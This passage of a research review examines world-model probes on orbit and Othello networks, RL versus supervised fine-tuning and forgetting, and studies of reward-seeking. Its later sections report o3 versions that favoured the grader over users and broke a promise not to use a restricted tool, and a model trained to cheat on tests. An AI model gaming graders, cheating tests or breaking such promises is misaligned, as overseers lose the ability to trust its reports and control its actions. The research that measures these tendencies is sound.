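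A network can therefore change its features a lot and still only memorise its training data, while one whose initial features already suit the task can generalise with very little change to them.

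## Whether a model that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he had worked out that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also covers tides and cannonballs. A network trained to predict orbits could rely on the shapes of the orbits or on the law of force, and its predictions might look the same in both cases. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which by giving such a network new tasks and very little data. They reasoned that if it had learned Newtonian mechanics, its guesses on those tasks should depend on masses, positions and velocities.

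Vafa and colleagues call their method an inductive bias probe. It tests a network against a postulated world model, which here means a set of states and a rule that assigns every input to one of them. In the board game Othello, for example, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. Drawing on the no-free-lunch theorem, they treat the functions that a network tends to learn from small datasets as evidence of its bias.

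### How the probe works

In the simplest version, the researcher randomly labels each state 0 or 1, gives a small set of inputs the labels of their states, and fine-tunes a copy of the pretrained network on those inputs. The researcher records the copy's predictions on other inputs, then repeats the procedure with new random labels. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.

A small dataset may leave some states unlabelled, and then several predictions are equally legitimate. The probe therefore doesn't measure accuracy. It asks whether the network respects states, by treating inputs in the same state alike, and whether it distinguishes them, by treating inputs in different states differently:

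R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

Here φ(x) is the state of input x, and m_D is the network after fine-tuning on dataset D. The probabilities are averages over datasets and pairs of inputs.

Suppose a counter starts on the first of two squares and makes two moves. "Right, left" and "stay, stay" leave it on square 1, while "right, stay" and "stay, right" leave it on square 2. If each dataset labels only "stay, stay" and "stay, right", the two labels are equal half the time.

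| How the learner predicts | R-IB | D-IB | Rescaled R-IB | Rescaled D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the final square | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| By whether the moves include "right" | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| By a coin toss for each input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The second learner fits both training examples, but it gives "right, left" the label of square 2. Its labels for the two square 1 inputs match only half the time, and its labels for the two square 2 inputs always match, so R-IB is 0.75. Of the four pairs of inputs from different squares, two always get matching labels and two get them half the time, so D-IB is 0.25. The last two rows show why the probe needs both scores. Even a perfect learner has a D-IB of only 0.5 here, because random labels often match. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative.

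When outputs are continuous, two predictions are almost never exactly equal. The general version measures how well the prediction for one input can be guessed from the prediction for another:

Î(x, x′) = −min_h E_D[ ℓ( h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′) ) ].

The researcher chooses the family of functions that h comes from, and ℓ is a loss. In the orbit experiment, h leaves the prediction unchanged and ℓ is squared error, so Î is minus the average squared difference between the two predictions. The researchers compare the network with an oracle that learns from the same datasets but receives the true states. They group pairs of inputs by the oracle's value of Î and average the network's value within each group. If the network generalises as the oracle does, its average matches the oracle's value in every group.

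### The orbit experiment

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 1.4% of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and treated each bin as a token, like a word in a text. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next token. Its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999 in solar systems that were not in its training data. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

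For the probe, the state consisted of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and each of the 100 tasks was a linear function of the state. The fine-tuned copies matched the oracle poorly because they often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict force vectors in our solar system, giving it the true vectors at 1% of the points. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly. The oracle, which averaged the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar states, did well.

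They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression, an automated search for short formulas, to describe the transformer's predictions. The correct formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², but the search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). It recovered the correct formula all five times when applied to the oracle's predictions.

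Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. But according to their appendix, all five samples came from the same test set. When no short formula fits a set of predictions well, the search may return whichever formula happens to fit that sample best. The formulas are therefore good evidence that the predictions follow no simple law, but weaker evidence that the network applies five different laws.

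### Lattice and Othello

The finite version of the probe suits two other problems. In the lattice problem, a marker on a line of up to five positions moves left, moves right or stays put, and the state is its position. In Othello, the state is the arrangement of pieces on 64 squares. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move, including simple recurrent networks (RNNs), LSTMs and two versions of Mamba, a newer design that also carries a running memory. All five learned the rules, with top predictions that were legal every time on the lattice and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello.

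The table shows each rescaled score without pretraining and then with it. The lattice has five positions.

| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
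| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

On the lattice, pretraining helped every network respect states, but the transformer still scored lowest. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) offers a likely reason. Recurrent networks update a stored state at every step, as tracking a position requires, and transformers have no such built-in update. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tries to supply one by also training a transformer to predict its own next internal state, and reports more compact representations.

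The transformer's Othello result is the most striking. Pretraining on 20 million games left its R-IB unchanged, at 0.703 against 0.708, and lowered its D-IB. But the R-IB without pretraining is suspiciously high for a network that starts with no information about Othello. Openings that reach the same board usually contain the same moves in a different order, and a transformer with random weights may respond only weakly to order. Vafa and colleagues tried to remove this shortcut by choosing openings that all contain the same ten moves, but they also scored the shorter sequences within those openings, which contain different moves.

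Pretraining did help the networks learn three less artificial tasks: judging which player had more pieces, whether black had more pieces in the top or bottom half of the board, and whether black held more of the edge. It improved all five kinds of network on all three tasks, and raised the transformer's accuracy on the first from 75.4% to 95.6%.

Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores did better on these tasks. They report unsigned correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB). The scores in their tables give correlations of the same size across the ten networks, but all three are negative, meaning that networks with higher ratios tended to be less accurate. The RNN without pretraining has by far the highest ratio, about 23, because its nearly random predictions give it a D-IB of 0.990, and it was the least accurate on two of the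 three tasks. The ratio is therefore a poor summary of the two scores, and these figures don't support using it to predict how well a network will transfer.

### Boards with the same legal moves

If the networks don't generalise by board, they may generalise by something coarser, such as the set of legal next moves. Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, and training a network only to predict the next move doesn't directly require it to tell them apart. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Mamba network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on the board it drew frequently matched those on the true board.

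They also calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.458 on the first kind and 0.625 on the second, so it was more likely to confuse boards that allow the same moves. The other networks showed the same pattern in Othello and on the lattice, where every position except the two ends allows all three moves.

Similarity between states could produce part of this gap. On a five-position lattice, positions with the same legal moves are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for positions with different legal moves. Othello boards with the same legal moves may also look more alike than other pairs. A network that generalised by closeness alone would also show a gap, so a stricter test would compare pairs that are equally far apart.

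### Reading states from activations

Researchers usually look for a world model by training a small classifier, often linear, to read the state from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. This method gives much more favourable results in Othello. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts that earlier researchers used linear classifiers to read the board from the activations of a transformer with 25 million parameters. When they altered the activations along the directions those classifiers used, the transformer's moves changed accordingly.

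Both findings can be true, because the intervention shows that the network uses the board to choose its next move, while the inductive bias probe tests whether it uses the board to learn something else. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar gap in image networks, whose features contained information about birds that the head hardly used.

Vafa and colleagues give two reasons for preferring their method to using a classifier to read the state from a network's activations. Several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and a classifier can't show which one the network uses. The result can also depend on how the researcher describes the state. For example, a linear classifier is more accurate when Othello pieces are labeled "mine" and "yours" than when they are labeled black and white. R-IB and D-IB depend only on whether two inputs share a state.

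Readable states also don't guarantee correct dynamics. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) built a planner for balancing a pole on a cart, gave it the exact state, and added noise to its rule for how the state changes. The state remained perfectly readable, but the planner's performance fell. Readout accuracy can still be a useful predictor. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) found that, in models trained on Rubik's Cube, it strongly predicted how much later reinforcement learning would help when only the amount of pretraining varied.

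### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

The probe changes the network it measures. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this is why the force predictions failed, and cite feature distortion as a cause. They repeated the force experiment with a transformer of the same size, comparing full fine-tuning with a linear readout from its frozen tenth block. They tested both on 50 sets of solar systems unlike the training data.

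| Method | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Linear readout of frozen activations | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 0.05 | 81.5 |

The raw positions are a useful control because they show that the readout could not have computed the force without the network. Fine-tuning changed the deep layers most, reducing their CKA similarity to the originals to below 0.2. It also made speed and distance harder to read from the neurons that changed most. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, while the pretraining data covered a wide range of stellar masses.

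This is strong evidence that the pretrained transformer contained much of the information needed for the force, but weaker evidence that it had learned Newton's law. The readout learned from 10,000 trajectories, far more data than the few labelled points in our solar system. Symbolic regression on its output gave several candidate formulas. Internò and colleagues list three, and only the most complicated contains 1/r², along with a leftover sine term. They repeated only the force test, so the result of the 100 small tasks still stands.

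Vafa and colleagues could also reply that developers do fine-tune their models, and that a network that loses its knowledge during fine-tuning has a poor inductive bias for the new task. That is reasonable if "inductive bias" covers both the pretrained weights and the fine-tuning method, but it doesn't show what the weights contained beforehand. Running the 100-task probe with frozen features, or with LP-FT, would help to separate what the weights contained from the effect of fine-tuning.

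The scores also depend on the fine-tuning settings. In Othello, increasing the number of fine-tuning steps from 50 to 500 barely affected the transformer's scores, but increasing the number of examples from 10 to 500 lowered its R-IB from 0.862 to 0.578 and raised its D-IB from 0.363 to 0.853. A single pair of scores therefore describes a network at one dataset size.

### Which state to test for

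Newton's formula for the force includes the planet's own mass, but that mass hardly affects the orbit. In the main simulations, the planets had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass and didn't pull on one another. The transformer therefore had to predict a force that depends on a mass it could barely infer from the orbit, whereas the oracle received both masses directly.

Two of the researchers' other results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. For our own solar system, they rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. This removes the effect of the masses, but the predictions were still poor. They also pretrained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the orbits. Symbolic regression then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

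The choice of coordinates is harder to dismiss. The finite version of the probe doesn't depend on how the state is written, but the orbit version uses linear functions of the state. For a given star, the shape and orientation of the ellipse and the planet's place on it contain the same information as the planet's position and velocity. A quantity that is linear in one description generally isn't linear in the other. A transformer that stored orbits as ellipses could therefore do badly on these tasks even if it contained all the information needed to solve them.

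### Tokens, noise and context length

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in pretraining. When each coordinate bin is a separate token, neighbouring positions start with unrelated random codes, and the network has to learn from data that they are close together. In the transformer Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of position from these codes had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

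In a simpler problem with sine waves, the error of this map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33),

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning the law of gravity, since the force depends on distance. That seems too strong, because the transformer predicted positions almost perfectly despite the poor map, and Internò and colleagues could read the force fairly well from a deeper layer in their replication.

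The alternative is to give the network plain coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up as the network's predictions are fed back into it, sometimes until the predicted orbit runs into the Sun. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network less sensitive to such errors. With the best amount of noise, plain coordinates gave more accurate orbits than tokens at every dataset size they tried.

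Even then, the network did not mainly compute forces. What it computed depended on how many past positions it could see.

| Past positions available | R² for reading the force | R² for reading the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler did. With two, it has to do something closer to Newton's calculation. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

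r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

and the only term it can't copy from the input is the acceleration a, which is proportional to the force. The first two terms also magnify independent errors in the two positions by √5, or about 2.2. This helps to explain why the network with the longer context, which can average over many points, predicted orbits more accurately.

So Kepler's method is better than Newton's for this training objective, and a network with a long context isn't failing when it adopts Kepler's. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) gives another example of a model learning a regularity like Kepler's. The model was trained on simulated positions and velocities, and the frequencies of its internal components fell with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law.

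Recovering Newtonian forces also depended on an easy dataset. Liu and colleagues used the same star mass throughout, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In the original data, the star's mass varied tenfold. A network can't infer that mass from two positions, so it would need at least a third. They also checked for forces only with linear readouts. They did not test whether their two-position network would use forces to learn new tasks from a few examples, which is what the inductive bias probe measures.

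### Large language models

Running the full probe on a commercial language model would mean fine-tuning it many times, so Vafa and colleagues instead ran a smaller test on three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet around a star and gave the size of the force at ten of them, without mentioning that the numbers were forces. The models had to predict the remaining values. Most of their predictions were poor, and symbolic regression again failed to recover Newton's law, although the formulas it produced were simpler than those for the orbit transformer. Newton's law must have appeared many times in the models' training data, so the difficulty was in recognising that it applied. The experiment is weak evidence about current models because it used only five solar systems and newer models have since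 overtaken the three it tested.

*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests language models more directly, by asking agents to work out the laws of simulated worlds that differ from ours. In one world, an agent correctly found that the central force falls as 1/r instead of 1/r². But it missed a constant northward push on the particles, wrongly concluded that all of them attract one another, and scored 4 out of 10 for its explanation. The agent had to write its law as a program, so the benchmark could run it and compare the predicted motion with the true motion.

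## What reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning change in language models

Fine-tuning every layer of the orbit transformer seems to have destroyed much of what it had computed about forces. Language models can similarly lose old abilities when developers train them on a new task, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers mostly do this training in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

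Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that RL caused much less forgetting than SFT when both reached the same performance on the new task. A task usually has many solutions, and they attribute the difference to RL's implicit bias towards those that stay close to the model's original behaviour.

Three experiments trained a small open language model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on maths problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools respectively. The RL runs gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote the worked solutions to the maths problems and GPT-4o wrote those to the chemistry questions. A fourth experiment trained a robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulator.

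The team measured forgetting as the drop in scores on unrelated tests, such as general knowledge, common sense and programming for the language model, and opening and closing drawers for the robot. Settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, so the team trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the unrelated tests hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply in maths, where even small gains came with large drops. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT.

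### Measuring the distance from the original model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ).

The sum runs over all answers y, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is the average, over answers drawn from p, of the logarithm of how many times more likely p makes each answer than q does. It is zero when p and q are the same, and it usually changes if they swap places.

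Suppose the original model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5, a common right answer with probability 0.4 and a rarer right answer with probability 0.1. Any model that never gives the wrong answer solves the task.

| New model | Wrong | Common right answer | Rarer right answer | KL(new, original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the right answers in their old proportions | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
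| Gives both right answers equally often | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Gives only the common one | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Gives only the rarer one | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

All four have perfect accuracy, and SFT can produce any of them, depending on the answers in its training data. If the person or model that wrote those answers happened to prefer the rarer one, SFT would change the model a lot with no gain in accuracy.

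### What predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem with handwritten digits so that they could train many models to convergence. A network's answer counts as correct if it is any even digit for an even number, or any odd digit for an odd one. They pretrained a three-layer network on this task and on pictures of clothing, continued training on the digits alone, and measured how much worse it then did on the clothing pictures.

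During pretraining, each image had a random label of the correct parity, so a network that had learned this distribution perfectly would give each of the five correct labels a probability of 0.2. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Fitting it would raise KL(new, original) to log 5, or 1.61, even though the original network already solved the task. Fitting a second dataset, which used two labels for each parity, would give a KL of 0.92.

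Forgetting followed a single curve across both datasets and RL when plotted against KL(original, new), measured on the new task. The table shows how well a quadratic curve in each quantity predicted forgetting, where an R² of 1 means a perfect fit.

| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original, new) | 0.96 |
| KL(new, original) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute change in probabilities) | 0.80 |
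| Change in weights, best of three measures | 0.58 |
| Change in activations, better of two measures | 0.55 |

For the language models, KL(original, new) had an R² of 0.71, compared with 0.96 in the toy experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates. They write that no other quantity approached its predictive power, but KL(new, original) had an R² of 0.93 in the toy experiment, which is surely close to 0.96. This closeness matters because their theory is about KL(new, original).

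The low score for activations is a little surprising, since changed features were the supposed cause of the damage in the work on feature distortion. In the language models, RL preserved features much better than SFT. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, a local variant of the similarity score CKA was 0.94 between the original model and the RL model, and 0.56 between the original model and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task. So feature change accompanied forgetting in that comparison, even though its size predicted forgetting poorly across the digit networks.

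The team also ruled out an earlier idea, that RL causes less forgetting because it changes only a few weights. Their models used a low-precision number format, which rounded many of RL's small updates to zero. With higher precision, RL changed the weights densely and performed just as well.

Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain why a large change on the new task should harm old ones. They also don't know whether the relationship holds for the largest models. The use of RL has grown a great deal. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week run that generated over 100 million attempts at tasks.

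### The model's own answers and the wrong ones

RL differs from SFT in two ways that could each reduce forgetting. It trains on-policy, meaning on answers the current model generates, and it pushes the model away from wrong answers. A concurrent study by Lai and colleagues attributed the reduced forgetting to the use of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions, one for each combination of training on-policy or not and using wrong answers or not.

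| | Learns from wrong answers too | Learns only from right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | GRPO, the standard RL method here | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Answers from elsewhere | SimPO | SFT |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to sampling answers from the model, discarding the wrong ones and running SFT on the rest. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much as SFT. Training on the model's own answers therefore seems to matter more for limiting forgetting than training on wrong answers. However, this comparison covered only one task, and SimPO differs from the other methods in its loss function as well as its data.

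Shenfeld and colleagues ran two further experiments using SFT with better data. For the digits, they worked out which labels would solve the task with the least change from the pretrained network. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. In the other experiment, SFT on answers generated by an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

RL's advantage therefore comes from the answers it trains on, which another method can use just as well. This makes "bias" a slightly awkward word here. In SFT, the developer chooses the answers, so the data largely determines the solution. A developer running RL supplies only questions and a grader, and on-policy sampling determines which of the possible right answers the model trains on. The preference among right answers is in that sense a real implicit bias, but it acts through data that the model generates.

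### Why sampling keeps a model close

Imagine an idealised form of RL that samples many answers, discards the wrong ones and refits the model perfectly to what remains. In the example, this gives 0.8 and 0.2. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other perfect solution has a smaller KL(new, original). The divergence of any perfect solution is

KL(new, original) = −log P(right) + KL(new, filtered),

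where P(right) is the original model's accuracy and "filtered" is the original model with its wrong answers removed. The first term is 0.69 in the example and no solution can avoid it. Giving only the rarer answer adds another 1.61.

Their main theorem extends this to models that can't represent every set of probabilities. For these models, repeated filtering and refitting converge to the perfect solution with the smallest KL(new, original) among those the model can represent. The proof requires a reward of 0 or 1, refitting errors with a finite sum, and a family of models with a convenient geometric shape, which neural networks do not in general have.

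The theorem and the forgetting result measure KL divergence in opposite directions. KL(original, new) is infinite for every solution in the table above, because each gives zero probability to an answer that the original model gave half the time. Trained networks don't reach exactly zero, however. If the new model still gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, the closest way to divide the other 99% is four to one in either direction. The direction therefore doesn't change which solution is closest in this example, though it could in a network that can't represent the ideal split.

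### How a right answer can disappear

Real RL takes small steps and does not refit the model completely each time, and this changes the result. Let the model have a separate score for each answer, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. A policy-gradient step, the basic RL update, raises the score of a right answer in proportion to

P(answer) × (1 − P(right)).

The common right answer starts four times as likely as the rarer one, so its score rises four times as fast. With very small steps, the rarer answer's probability first rises slightly, to about 10.7% when the model is right 72% of the time. At 99% accuracy, the rarer answer has fallen to 3.2% and the common one has risen to 95.8%. KL(new, original) is then 0.76, compared with a minimum of 0.64 for that accuracy. If training went on forever, the rarer answer would vanish and the divergence would approach 0.92,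 which is more than the theorem's 0.69 but far below 2.30. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the refitting errors of such small steps add up without limit.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about RL with automatically checked answers. It derives an equation like the ones biologists use for competing populations, in which a problem-solving strategy becomes more common if its incentive is above average and less common if it is below. A correct but specialised strategy can fall below the average and disappear because an easier one has a higher incentive. RL can thus preserve old abilities while narrowing the range of strategies a model uses on the new task.

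### Strategies that work in many environments

A strategy that is less common at the start can win if it works across many tasks. Suppose training covers N tasks, each like the example. In each task, the common right answer comes from a trick that works only there and has its own score. The rarer right answer comes from a general method that works in every task and has a single shared score. After one step on every task, each trick's score has risen in proportion to 0.4, and the general method's in proportion to 0.1 × N. With more than four tasks, the general method gains faster and eventually takes almost all the probability. KL(new, original) on each task then approaches 2.30, the largest value in the table. The same total number of steps on a single task would have favoured the trick.

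Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a general mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that quantifies the pressures making a trait more or less common during RL. The team tested it on several RL pipelines. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as working out what the grader will reward and doing that.

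*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model. In the model, reward-directed reasoning can dominate by the end of training no matter how unlikely it is at the start, provided the training is varied enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when its starting probability and the variety of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales. The N-task example also has such a boundary, because the number of tasks needed equals the ratio of the two starting probabilities.

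These arguments depend on how well an update in one environment carries over to the others, and the N-task example assumes that it carries over completely. They also imply that training favours anything general, harmful or not. A reader of *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic probably carries over well and has nothing to do with pleasing a grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the same reasoning to compare two kinds of undesirable model. A model that seeks reward only as a means to a hidden long-term goal needs extra reasoning that training never uses, so that reasoning might fade and leave a model that simply seeks reward.

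Feature salience is another influence, alongside generality. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained RL agents on more than 100 different sequences and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features drove how the agents generalised, much as strong or simple features often do in image classifiers.

### Whether a model follows the user or the grader

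A model that does what the grader rewards behaves identically to one that does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The dominoes posed the same problem when the digit and the picture both predicted the label. The remedy is again to create a conflict, here between what the grader rewards and what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this by changing what models believed about their graders.

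They wrote synthetic papers, news articles and textbooks in which, for example, graders reward one way of writing a loop in the programming language Python (a list comprehension) and users prefer another (a for-loop). They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Neither copy saw a preference in its instructions, because a capable model might not believe a claim there, or might recognise it as a test. The measure is

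grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the grader prefers for-loops).

In both terms, the user's preference is the opposite of the grader's. If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the user would have a negative gap. Reversing the preferences also cancels any increase in comprehensions that comes simply from reading about them.

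Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of an RL run that included no safety training. They used three features of coding style and 14 sets of coding tasks. The versions often favored the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership, and on average they did so more strongly late in training than early. Preferences between pairs that left out the grader, such as users and a fictional EU law, changed much less, so it is unlikely that the late versions had merely become better at learning from the documents.

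The effect was larger in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. As the longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports, the two copies broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
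| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was about as dishonest before it read any documents as in the 87% condition, so most of the difference came from learning that the grader valued honesty. For the early version, both sets of documents lowered its rate of dishonesty well below the starting value, probably because all of them drew attention to honesty.

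The team checked the measure on models with known aims. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on tests for reward. This version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second model that had learned to cheat less thoroughly. The team also trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, they used the measure to correctly identify whom each model was trained to please.

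This is good evidence that the late versions depended more on their beliefs about the grader, but weaker evidence of a bias among equally rewarded strategies, because graders make mistakes. If the grader sometimes rewarded code that users would not want, following the grader rather than the user earned more reward in training, and the model learned to do so from the data. Separating the two explanations would require a training run in which the grader's rewards always match the intended behaviour. If reward-seeking still grew in that run, only a bias could explain it.

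The result may also depend on the model or its training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but it suggests that RL with checkable answers doesn't always produce reward-seeking. If the argument about variety is right, a shorter or narrower RL run should produce less reward-seeking.

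### Which alignment training carries over

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the training situations. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI ran RL on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness. The model improved outside the domains it was trained on, and the improvements persisted when users tried to undermine them. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b with their own data, but the gains were much weaker on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. The models may also differ in inductive bias, but they can't distinguish this from the other two explanations with their experiment.

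*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic that compared kinds of training data on older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved scores on that test, but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the test put the model itself in the dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

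The test score alone could not have shown which models had changed more broadly, just as accuracy on familiar images doesn't show whether a classifier uses the bird or the background. But the comparison varied the content of the training data, so its results are more about the data than about inductive bias. Advice on a dilemma may state reasons that an example of good conduct leaves out, in which case the models learned different things. Measuring the bias would require training models with different pretraining on the same data, or training one model on that data by different methods, and comparing how broadly the good behaviour generalizes.
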